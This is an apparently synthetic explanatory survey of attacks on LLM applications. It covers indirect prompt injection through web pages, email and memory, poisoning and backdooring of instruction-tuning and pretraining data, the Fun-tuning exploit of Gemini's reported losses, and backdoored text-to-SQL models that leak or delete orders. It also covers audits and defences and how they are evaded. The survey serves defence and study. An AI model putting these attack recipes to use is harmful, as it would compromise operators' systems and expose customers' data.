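# Attacks on LLM applications through instruction tuning, plugins, retrieval memory and embeddings

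## The parts of an LLM application and how attackers reach them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which word or word fragment (a token) is likely to come next and adding it. On its own, it only produces text. An LLM application connects the model to other components, such as a document store or tools that query a database and send email. Companies build these applications because they can look things up and act on what they find. However, an outsider who can influence the text the model processes may also be able to influence what the application does.

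Attackers usually want something in a back-end component behind the model, such as a database, file system, mailbox, code interpreter, credential store or external service. In *LLM in the Middle*, a survey of threats and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) point out that the user of a plain chatbot fully controls what the model receives. In an integrated application, other software composes the model's input. In an agent, the model's output also determines, over several steps, which tools run. Much of the input to both integrated applications and agents may come from people the user has never heard of.

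### One request, from question to saved note

A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant that can query an order database, search a document store (return policies, manuals, product reviews), send email, and keep notes on customers. A customer writes that her lamp arrived cracked and asks what she can do.

Before the model runs, the application assembles the model's input. The input starts with the system prompt, which holds the shop's standing instructions, and a description of each tool, including its name, purpose and parameters. Notes from the customer's earlier sessions come next, then her message. The application also searches the document store and adds the passages that best match her question, in this case the policy on damaged goods.

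The model continues this text. Instead of an answer, it may produce a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The tool call has no effect until ordinary code in the application reads it, runs the query under the application's own database account, and appends the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and writes an answer saying that the policy covers her lamp, along with a call to the email tool to send her a return form. A last tool call saves a note about the damaged delivery, which the application will load the next time she writes. Such notes make up the assistant's long-term memory.

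The shop can also use tools written by others. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets applications discover and call tools on separate servers. If the shop connects to a courier's MCP server, that server supplies the names and descriptions of its tools. The application normally passes them to the model in the same text as the shop's instructions.

### Embeddings and retrieval

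Fetching the stored passages closest to a query and giving them to the model with the question goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). "Closest" needs a measure. A separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The application stores these lists in a vector database, turns the customer's question into a list of the same length, and compares. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$ with $n$ numbers each,

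$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}}$$

The value runs from −1 to 1 and is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but in a toy example with three, a question at (2, 1, 0) scores about 0.98 against a passage at (4, 2, 1) and about 0.14 against one at (0, 1, 3). The application would paste in the first passage and leave out the second.

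The formula ignores who wrote a document, so if an outsider gets one into the document store, the formula ranks it the same way as the shop's own policy. Attackers exploit this by planting documents.

### Why text from outside can act as an instruction

After its first training, a model continues text without any particular tendency to follow instructions in it. It may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore use instruction tuning, which trains the model further on pairs of instructions and desired responses until it follows instructions. This is one use of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

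The system prompt, the customer's message, the policy passage and the database row all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Applications put markers around the parts, but the markers are tokens too. Developers also train models to give the system prompt precedence. Models learn this as a tendency from examples, and no separate mechanism checks that they follow it.

In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats user input as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs cannot be fixed this way because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". In his view, the usual remedies (detecting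 attacks, training models to rank instructions above data, marking the data) all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

That is an unproven judgement about how current models work. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, first stated that no fool-proof prevention exists within the LLM (OWASP, 2023), then said it was unclear whether one exists (OWASP, 2024).

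### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and in most early cases a user typed something that overrode the developer's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker never interacts with the model directly. The attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads later, when an innocent user's request brings that content in. The attacker can publish the text and wait for a search to find it, email it to an inbox that an assistant processes, or hide it in a snippet that users copy and paste. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one.

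To test this, they built a chat application on two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older text-davinci-003, with tools much like the shop's: web search, email, an address book and a simple memory. Every tool returned prepared content, and the application could not reach any real system. In one test, an incoming email made the model read the address book and forward the message, so the injection could spread between inboxes like a computer worm. In another, the model saved part of the attack to memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation, which reactivated the injection.

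They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. The assistant could read the open page from a sidebar in the Edge browser, so the researchers hid instructions in comments in the page's code, where a visitor would not see them. The assistant then coaxed the user into giving their real name and urged them to follow a link. Instructions that Bing Chat's filter blocked when a user typed them got through when they came from the page. Injections were less effective against GitHub Copilot, a code-completion product, because they depended heavily on the surrounding code and lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

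Greshake and colleagues present example conversations but no success rates, so their work shows that these attacks are possible but gives little evidence of how often they would happen. The models are also outdated. The structural weakness remains, according to David C, who wrote almost three years later that current LLMs still enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in a prompt.

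Their attacks also provide different evidence depending on the target, a distinction that matters for later research too. The attack on their own chat application was a **laboratory demonstration**, meaning an attack on a system that the researchers built or configured for the test. It shows that the mechanism works under the permissions and filters they chose. The attack on Bing Chat was a **product demonstration**, meaning researchers attacked a product that real customers use. It shows whether the mechanism works against a vendor's actual design, but only for one version of the product, and in this case the researchers played the victim. An **attack in the wild** is carried out by someone other than researchers against real targets. Only this kind of attack shows that someone with bad intentions found the method worth the effort.

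### The confused deputy and the three conditions

Suppose someone posts a review of the lamp that contains instructions for the shop's assistant. When a customer asks about the lamp, the search returns the review, and the model produces a query for other people's addresses followed by a call to the email tool. The application uses its own account on the order database to run the query on behalf of the reviewer, who has no account there.

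Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. OWASP applied the term to indirect injection in 2023. David C adds that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but an LLM is "inherently confusable", so designers should try to limit the damage.

To reach a back-end component by way of the model, an attacker needs three things:

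1. a channel that influences the model or its inputs;
2. an action that the application will carry out;
3. permissions that allow the harm.

Attackers can reach the shop's LLM application through channels other than its chat box. Tuning examples shape the model itself. Tool descriptions and tool results enter the model's input, and hiding instructions in them is called tool poisoning. Reviews, manuals and saved notes also enter the input. Someone who can write to the vector database can change which passages the search returns.

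Even a very modest action can leak data from an LLM application. Sending email is an obvious way, but Greshake and colleagues note that read operations are enough, since a search query or a request for a web page can carry information to whoever runs the site. OWASP describes an even smaller action, in which the model's answer includes an image link with a summary of the conversation in its address. The user's browser sends the summary when it loads the image.

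Permissions determine how much damage an attack can do. If the order tool runs under an account that can read every order, an injected query can read them all too. If the application's code restricts each lookup to the logged-in customer, the same injection exposes only that customer's orders. According to David C, the damage can be no worse than what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. An attacker needs all three conditions to reach the back end this way, and even then the attack can fail because the model may ignore the planted text.

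### The direct route

An attacker can also bypass the model and attack the software around it, including the order tool, the web server, the vector database and the libraries they use. If the email tool inserts a recipient's address into a system command without checking it, anyone who can send that tool a request may be able to run commands on its host. Better training of the model would not prevent this, because the attack doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The attacker needs access to the flawed code and gains whatever permissions it has.

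Moia and colleagues give examples of such ordinary faults, including compromised plugins in developers' own tools and web interfaces that let outsiders execute code because they don't validate input. They also mention that a fault in open-source software ChatGPT depended on exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details.

Some attacks use both routes. One entry on OWASP's 2023 list, insecure output handling, covers applications that pass the model's output straight to a system shell, the program that runs typed commands. The attacker uses a prompt to make the model output a chosen command, and the application's code gives the attacker control of the machine by passing that command to the shell unchecked.

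### OWASP's list of risks, 2023 to 2026

Practitioners take their names for most of these weaknesses from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. For the 2023 edition, contributors wrote up 43 threats and voted to narrow them to ten. The second edition, labeled 2025, appeared in November 2024. The latest edition (OWASP, 2026) came out in August 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the order of its entries.

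| Rank | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| 4 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| 5 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
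| 6 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| 7 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| 8 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| 9 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| 10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

The 2025 edition dropped the entry for insecure plugin design, which covered plugins with unchecked inputs and poor access control. The project leads gave no reason in their opening letter, but they wrote that they had expanded the entry on excessive agency (granting too much functionality, permission or autonomy) with agents and plugins in mind. The emphasis thus moved from how well a plugin is written to how much the application lets it do. Badly written tools still exist, but they no longer have their own entry.

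OWASP added *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* because practitioners had asked for guidance on securing RAG. The entry covers poisoned documents, leaks between customers who share a vector database, and inversion, which recovers a text from its embedding.

The 2026 edition kept all ten categories and moved eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. System prompt leakage became hidden context exposure, which also covers tool descriptions and other material that the application gives the model but that users are not meant to see.

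For this edition OWASP also compared its experts' ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. The most awkward disagreement was over prompt injection, which the experts ranked first but which would not have made the list on raw incident counts, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would look much the same if attackers had found easier ways in.

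## Poisoned tuning data and misused fine-tuning services

An attacker who gets examples into the tuning data can influence the model before any customer uses it, and doesn't have to do anything once the application is running. Suppose the shop tunes its support assistant on about a thousand pairs of questions and answers, some from old conversations and some from a public dataset, and an attacker wrote ten of them. Security researchers call this poisoning, which means placing attacker-written items in data that a system will learn from or retrieve. In several experiments, ten poisoned pairs in a thousand were enough to affect the model's behavior.

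### How a few pairs change a tuned model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For each instruction $x$ and desired response $y$, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. With $N$ clean pairs and $M$ pairs from the attacker, marked with asterisks, the program looks for weights that make the total as small as possible:

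$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i\mid x_i;\theta)\;-\;\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P(y_j^{*}\mid x_j^{*};\theta)$$

If the model gives the attacker's response a probability of 1%, that training pair adds about 4.6 to the loss. At 90%, it adds about 0.1. Making the attacker's response likely therefore lowers the loss, just as learning the shop's returns policy does.

Clean pairs could undo this only by pushing the same weights the other way, and most of them have no bearing on the attacker's case. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, use a much simpler program to work out which examples do the most damage. It labels a text positive or negative by counting phrases and adding up a weight for each. For a text that carries a positive label, the loss changes with the weight $w_T$ of the attacker's chosen phrase at the rate

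$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T}=-\frac{x_T}{1+e^{\,w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_Vx_V}}$$

where $x_i$ is the number of times phrase $i$ occurs in the text and $V$ is the number of phrases the program knows. A text without the attacker's phrase has $x_T=0$. The rate is then zero, and the text leaves that weight where it was, however many such texts the dataset holds. The formula also gives the attacker a recipe, since the rate is largest for texts that repeat the phrase and that the program would otherwise label negative. A language model shares its weights among phrases, so clean data can interfere more than in this toy case, but examples chosen with the formula worked on language models too.

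An attacker can create a backdoor by tying the new behaviour to a trigger, such as a rare phrase, so that the behaviour appears only when the trigger is in the input. In the shop's case, the attacker would later have to get the phrase into a message, a review or an order note. Until then the assistant behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

The attacker can instead tie the behaviour to a topic or task. For example, every customer who asks the assistant to compare couriers might get an answer that favours one company. Nobody has to supply a trigger, and the poisoned pairs need not contain an odd phrase that a filter could find. However, the behaviour appears in ordinary use, so someone who tests that task and knows what to look for may notice it.

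Quite a few people could insert such pairs. Wan and colleagues point out that the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions invites anyone to submit tasks, and that OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts that users had typed into its website. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the human preference ratings that developers use to train a model after instruction tuning. Developers also buy examples from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but they add that the feasibility of this is less well studied than the poisoning of public web pages.

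The poisoning experiments described below are all laboratory demonstrations, and none of the studies reports an attack in the wild.

### Early results, 2023 and 2024

Wan and colleagues put poisoned examples into five of ten classification datasets, then tuned open models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on all ten. The examples linked a film character's name to positive labels. The researchers then tested the models on negative texts containing the name, drawn from thirteen tasks the models had not trained on. With 100 falsely labelled examples, a 3-billion-parameter model called 92.8% of these texts positive, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. A manual check might catch false labels, so the researchers also tried correctly labelled examples. With 100 of these, the rate was 55.6%, and with 400 it was 77.6%.

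In a second experiment, the poisoned examples were meant to teach the model to repeat the trigger phrase whatever the task. Instead, the tuned model mostly broke down and gave answers that averaged two characters. The attack's effect depended heavily on spreading the poisoned examples across training tasks. When all 756 were in just two tasks, the trigger phrase lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point drop for an unpoisoned model.

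The effect of model size differed between these experiments. The 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one. Under the broader attack, the largest model lost the fewest points, 25.0 compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

The same study tested two simple defences. Poisoned examples tend to have a high loss early in training, so a developer can train briefly, discard the examples with the highest loss and start again. Discarding 6.3% of the data removed half of the poison and cut the misclassification rate to 35.2%, but lowered accuracy by three points. Timing matters because the loss on poisoned examples falls as the model learns them. After six passes through the data instead of two, removing half of the poison would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data. The second defence, stopping training after two passes, reduced the attack's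 success to 21.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%.

Two other groups showed that poisoning can work without a strange phrase in an example. In *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023), Xu, Ma and colleagues poisoned the instruction that introduces the example and left the example and its label unchanged. In 2024, Yan, Yadav and colleagues described virtual prompt injection, which ties the behaviour to a kind of request, such as a request for Python code. The tuned model responded to such requests as if the user had added an instruction chosen by the attacker.

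### How many poisoned samples an attacker needs

Researchers had usually stated how much data an attacker must poison as a share of the training data. For example, Zhang and colleagues assumed in 2024 that an attacker controls 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the first training on a vast body of text. If an attack's success depends on that share, large models are safer, because developers train them on more data and the attacker must poison more of it.

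Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this in October 2025 by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times with different random starting points.

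Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high when a text is improbable, and counted a rise of 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

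The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

$$250\times 1{,}680=420{,}000\ \text{tokens},\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%$$

of the 260 billion tokens that the largest model trained on. For the smallest model, at its standard 12 billion tokens, the same documents make up 0.0035%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the larger dataset would have to place 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of this length.

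Gibberish output is a nuisance, but it doesn't give an attacker access to the back end. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without tuning the model further. To see whether the result depended on that choice, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned samples, rather than their share, again determined the outcome. Each poisoned sample was less effective when many were in the same batch (the group of examples used for one update of the weights).

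In the tuning experiments closest to the shop's situation, Souly and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Their datasets combined harmless pairs, harmful requests answered with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests that contained a trigger and received a compliant answer. They raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered harmful requests that the model complied with, depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data. One model, tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't.

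They repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The service is a commercial product, but the researchers acted as both attacker and customer, so this too is a laboratory demonstration.

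For the Llama runs they also searched for a simple formula that fits the success rate $S$ as a function of the dataset size $n$ and the number of poisoned examples $\beta$:

$$S(\beta,n)=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Setting $S$ to 0.8 gives about 30 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 for a dataset of 100,000, so the attacker needs only about four more examples when the dataset is 100 times larger. The researchers warn that other formulas fit similarly well and that small changes to the data can produce a different formula, so the curve should not be used beyond the range they tested.

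#### Percentage or absolute number

This evidence suggests that the absolute number of poisoned examples is the better measure of what an attacker has to do. But that number is "near-constant" only when the training method is fixed. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed to pass 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

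Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, offer weak evidence in the other direction. They poisoned two models with the same data, using a rare token as the trigger. The attack succeeded in 84 to 88% of cases on Meta's Llama 2, pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens, but in only 42 to 49% on Alibaba's Qwen3, pretrained on about 36 trillion. They suggest that the larger pretraining diluted the poison. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and the gap nearly disappears for some other triggers, such as an inserted sentence that makes the model refuse to answer.

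The percentage of poisoned examples still matters to a defender who checks data by hand. If 50 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads a random thousand will see one about half the time or less, and may not recognise it. If the dataset has only 1,000 examples, the same reviewer will read all 50 poisoned ones.

#### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Developers normally follow pretraining with instruction tuning and safety training, together called post-training. Souly and colleagues write that they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack, because they did not show that a backdoor persists through realistic post-training. In a small simulation of post-training, they trained their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples were enough to push the attack's success rate below 30%, and for Pythia the rate fell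 almost to zero.

That simulation favours the defender because it trained against the same behaviour the attacker had planted. A real developer would target that behaviour only by luck. Earlier findings on whether backdoors persist also conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors producing gibberish survived further tuning, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues, who did not plant their backdoors during pretraining, reported in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models.

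This limit applies less to a company like the shop, which tunes a finished model, often as the last step before release. There may then be no later training to weaken the poison's effect.

### Poisoning a task without a trigger

In *PoisonForge* (May 2026), Sun, Suri and colleagues measured the effect of ten poisoned examples without a trigger. They tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, plus ten poisoned examples from another task, such as writing a poem from a title. Each poisoned response included content of the attacker's choice, such as the name of a country. They used one language model to write these responses and another to pick the most natural-sounding ones.

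They scored each model on two quantities. The attack success rate is the share of outputs on the target task that contain the attacker's content. The spillover rate is the same share on unrelated tasks, and the attacker wants it close to zero.

On the poem task, the attack's average success rate across all models and variants was 38.8%. At least one variant exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models, and the highest success rate was 91.5%. Spillover averaged 0.47%, although three models averaged above 0.5%. Scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests changed by about one percentage point, so a developer relying on these tests would probably not notice the attack. The attack was much weaker on the two story-writing tasks, averaging 22.0% and 12.3%.

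The attacker's choices influenced the result more than model size did. Mentioning the content five times in each poisoned response instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. Longer outputs were harder to poison. With one mention of a fixed word, success averaged 33.7% for 100-word texts and 11.4% for 1,000-word texts.

The models could also learn to produce members of a category. In one variant, the ten poisoned responses contained seven different years, and the tuned models produced 39 different years on average, most of which were not in those responses. This didn't work with the names of famous people. The models repeated two or three names they had seen, and success with the category attack fell to 12.7%. A filter that searches outputs for the exact words found in suspicious training data would therefore miss much of the attack that used years and catch most of the one that used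 names.

The attacks' success depended heavily on the tuning method. Most of PoisonForge's experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of added ones. The success rate averaged 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full tuning, which adjusts all of the weights. Much of full tuning's apparent protection may have come from slow learning, because those runs used a learning rate ten times lower. In a follow-up study, *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) of Northeastern University fully tuned 72 poisoned models at two or more learning rates, with up to 50 poisoned examples in their main experiments. Sixteen of the attacks succeeded in at least 60% of outputs, all at the higher learning rate.

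PoisonForge shows that attackers can control which requests the poison affects. A country's name in a poem is harmless, but planting a brand or a false claim about a product would use the same mechanism. The paper does not test whether ten examples can also teach a model to make a particular database query or tool call, which is more complicated.

### Auditing a tuned model and poisoning it in defence

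*Localize-and-Detect*, from October 2026, describes an audit for this kind of poisoning. The auditor has the tuned model and its base model but not the tuning data, and does not know the target task or the planted content.

The audit starts from a list of candidate tasks, 141 in the study. On each task it gives both models the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $m$ is their average, the difference is

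$$D_{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_{t}p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{m(t)}$$

with the sum running over all possible next tokens $t$. It is zero when the models agree completely. Harmless tuning changes these probabilities too, so a large difference proves nothing. The audit therefore keeps the three tasks with the largest differences and collects 90 responses from each model on each of them. It raises an alarm when the same new word or phrase turns up in at least 60% of the tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's.

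Sun and colleagues tested the audit on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It identified the right task for 56 of them, including 45 of the 53 whose attack succeeded at least 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. It found 61 of 108 poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

These are good results for an auditor who starts with so little information, but the gaps are easy to describe and some are easy to exploit:

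- If the target task is missing from the candidate list, the audit nearly always fails. When the researchers removed it, the audit declared 100 of the 108 poisoned models clean.
- It looks for a recurring string. An attack that rotated among five names for the same thing kept its success rate above 60% and escaped.
- It ignores words that the base model also uses. Two of three successful attacks that planted a common word went undetected for this reason.
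- It found only 11 of the 55 attacks that succeeded less than 60% of the time. A shop could hardly accept an assistant that misleads every third customer who asks about a topic.

The clean part of the tuning data can also make the audit less accurate. When the researchers drew it from 40 or 100 of the listed tasks instead of 20, harmless changes took up more of the shortlist, and the audit identified the right task for at most two of 12 models, down from eight. With a shortlist of ten tasks, the audit again identified the right task for eight models, but it used about three times the resources.

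Tools that look for backdoor triggers are not enough to detect poisoned models. Sun and colleagues also ran a method by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model. It flagged two of four models that had a trigger and none of 18 models with a poisoned task, which is unsurprising because they had no trigger to reconstruct.

Kim and Lee proposed a defence in January 2026 that changes the model instead of inspecting it. The developer poisons the data a second time, on purpose, with four triggers of the developer's own, each paired with a string of random words. Tuning on this mixture leads the model to handle the attacker's trigger and the defensive ones in a partly shared way. The developer then trains the model to ignore the defensive triggers, using 128 clean examples that a person can check by hand, and hopes that the attacker's trigger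 stops working along with them. This last stage minimises

$$-\log P(y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{P(y\mid x_d)}{P(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)$$

averaged over the examples. Here $x_d$ is an instruction $x$ with a defensive trigger added, $y$ is the proper response, $y_d$ is the response with random words, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\lambda$, set to 0.1, controls the weight of the second term. The first term preserves ordinary behaviour. The second rewards the model for preferring the proper response even when the trigger is present.

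The researchers tested four kinds of trigger, including a sentence structure and a writing style, which made the model either rude or unwilling to answer. Without a defence, the attacks on the two larger models succeeded between 36% and 96% of the time. With the defence, they all succeeded less than 4% of the time. Training on the 128 clean examples alone was much less effective, leaving six of eight attacks on Llama 2 with success rates above 80%. The defence also reduced the quality of responses. Defended versions of Qwen3-8B properly followed between 76.6% and 88.9% of test instructions, compared with 90.4% for an unpoisoned version.

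These figures have several limitations. Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of the training data, about 10,000 examples, so the results do not show how well the defence works against a few dozen. All of their attacks used triggers, and a poisoned task may not merge with a defensive trigger in the same way. They describe defending against several simultaneous attackers as an open problem. The method is also sensitive to the number of defensive triggers. With six instead of four on a small model, the attacks succeeded again in 39 to 97% of cases, and with a single defensive trigger, one of the four attacks succeeded 99% of the time. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted has no direct way to check which number of triggers works.

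### When the attacker is a customer of the tuning service

Model vendors such as Google and OpenAI let customers tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads examples, and the vendor runs the training and reports on its progress. Customers can damage their own copy of the model, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the customer does not intend it to.

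The service can also help someone attack other people's applications. In an indirect prompt injection, the application joins the attacker's planted text $x$ to its own trusted text $c$. The attacker wants the text that makes a chosen output $y^{*}$ most likely:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{x}\;-\log P(y^{*}\mid c,x;\theta)$$

People can write such text by hand and hope it works. A program with access to the value of this expression can do better by changing the text a little at a time and keeping the changes that lower the value. Several vendors, aware of this, have stopped reporting the probabilities behind a model's answers or now report only a few of them.

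The expression is also exactly what one training example contributes to the loss. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) noticed that Google's tuning service for Gemini reported this loss to customers. A customer could submit candidate texts as training examples and ask for updates so small that the model barely changed. The reported losses then described the original model, which other people's applications use. The service shuffled the examples, so the researchers also had to work out which loss belonged to which text.

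They took 40 handwritten injections from a public security benchmark by Meta and used a search program to add tokens around each one. The injections were meant to make the model misreport a document, for example, or direct the user to a fake password page. An attack counted as successful only if the answer did not reveal that something had interfered. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the reported losses.

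| Model | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The losses clearly helped, but the control accounts for nearly half of the improvement on both models. Part of the control's gain comes from the scoring, which took the best result for each injection over all rounds of the search. Attempts to send users to a fake password page succeeded in about 10% of cases on the newer model and 20% on the older one.

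Google's earlier tests of Gemini 1.5 Flash had success rates of only 0 to 9% after 15 million queries. In those tests, Google looked for a single addition that works everywhere, whereas Labunets and colleagues fitted the extra tokens to each injection separately. This is easier and closer to what an attacker with one target would do. Each injection took 90 tuning requests and 15 to 60 hours. The requests were free at the time, and answering the test prompts cost less than $10 in total.

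This counts as a product demonstration for the tuning service and the models, because paying developers used both. However, the test prompts came from a benchmark and were not connected to a mailbox or database. Both models are now old. The strengthened injections also worked more than 80% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, but those from the random search did about as well, so there is little evidence that the leaked losses helped against that model.

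The researchers informed Google in November 2024. In early April 2025 Google ruled out very small learning rates and set a minimum of four examples per batch, so that customers can no longer connect a reported loss to a single text. These limits also affect honest customers, who use the same settings to adapt a model carefully and the same reports to see whether training is working. Checking the uploaded examples would burden them less, but an attacker can disguise the content, and an injection that asks for a wrong summary contains nothing obviously forbidden. Labunets and colleagues attacked only Google's service, but they also compared other vendors' settings and found some that did not rule out the same approach, or had not always done so.

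## How a tampered model reaches databases, tools and host machines

Most of the poisoned models described so far only wrote bad text. In the shop's application, code acts on part of what the model writes, so a tampered model can also do harm by writing a database query or a tool call. Every tool has a schema, which sets out the tool's name and the type of each parameter. If a malicious call fits the schema, the application runs it as it would a harmless one, according to *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on backdoors in coding agents.

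### An ordinary question and two database accounts

Suppose the shop downloads a model tuned to turn customers' questions into SQL, the query language of most databases. The model's publisher gave it a backdoor triggered by an unusual punctuation mark. A customer asks where her lamp is and happens to type that mark. A correct query would select only the orders under her customer number. The tampered model leaves out that condition, so its query selects every customer's orders, and the application runs it under its own database account.

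The database runs a tampered model's SQL because the SQL is valid and comes from an authorised account. Parameterised queries don't prevent this, because the model writes the command itself.

The damage depends on what the account may do:

| Change to the query | Read-only account | Account that can also delete |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the condition on the customer | Returns every customer's orders | Returns every customer's orders |
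| Makes the database wait | Ties up the database, unless a time limit applies | Ties up the database, unless a time limit applies |
| Adds a command that deletes the order table | The database refuses the command | The shop loses the table, unless the interface accepts only one command at a time |

The read-only account protects the table from changes but still allows the leak. To prevent the leak, the shop could have the database limit each session to the logged-in customer's rows, so the tampered query would return only her own orders.

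If a customer triggers the backdoor by accident, the leaked addresses go to the shop's application and perhaps to the customer, so the model's publisher gains little. An attacker who wants the addresses can open a customer account, type the punctuation mark and read the answer. A backdoor that deletes the table harms the shop no matter who types the mark.

### Text-to-SQL models with backdoors

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack, which they call ToxicSQL, in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* Their attacker downloads a clean model, tunes it on a mixture of clean and poisoned pairs, and uploads it to a public hub for models and datasets, such as Hugging Face. The attacker needs no access to the victim's database, because a developer who finds the model on the hub connects it to the database.

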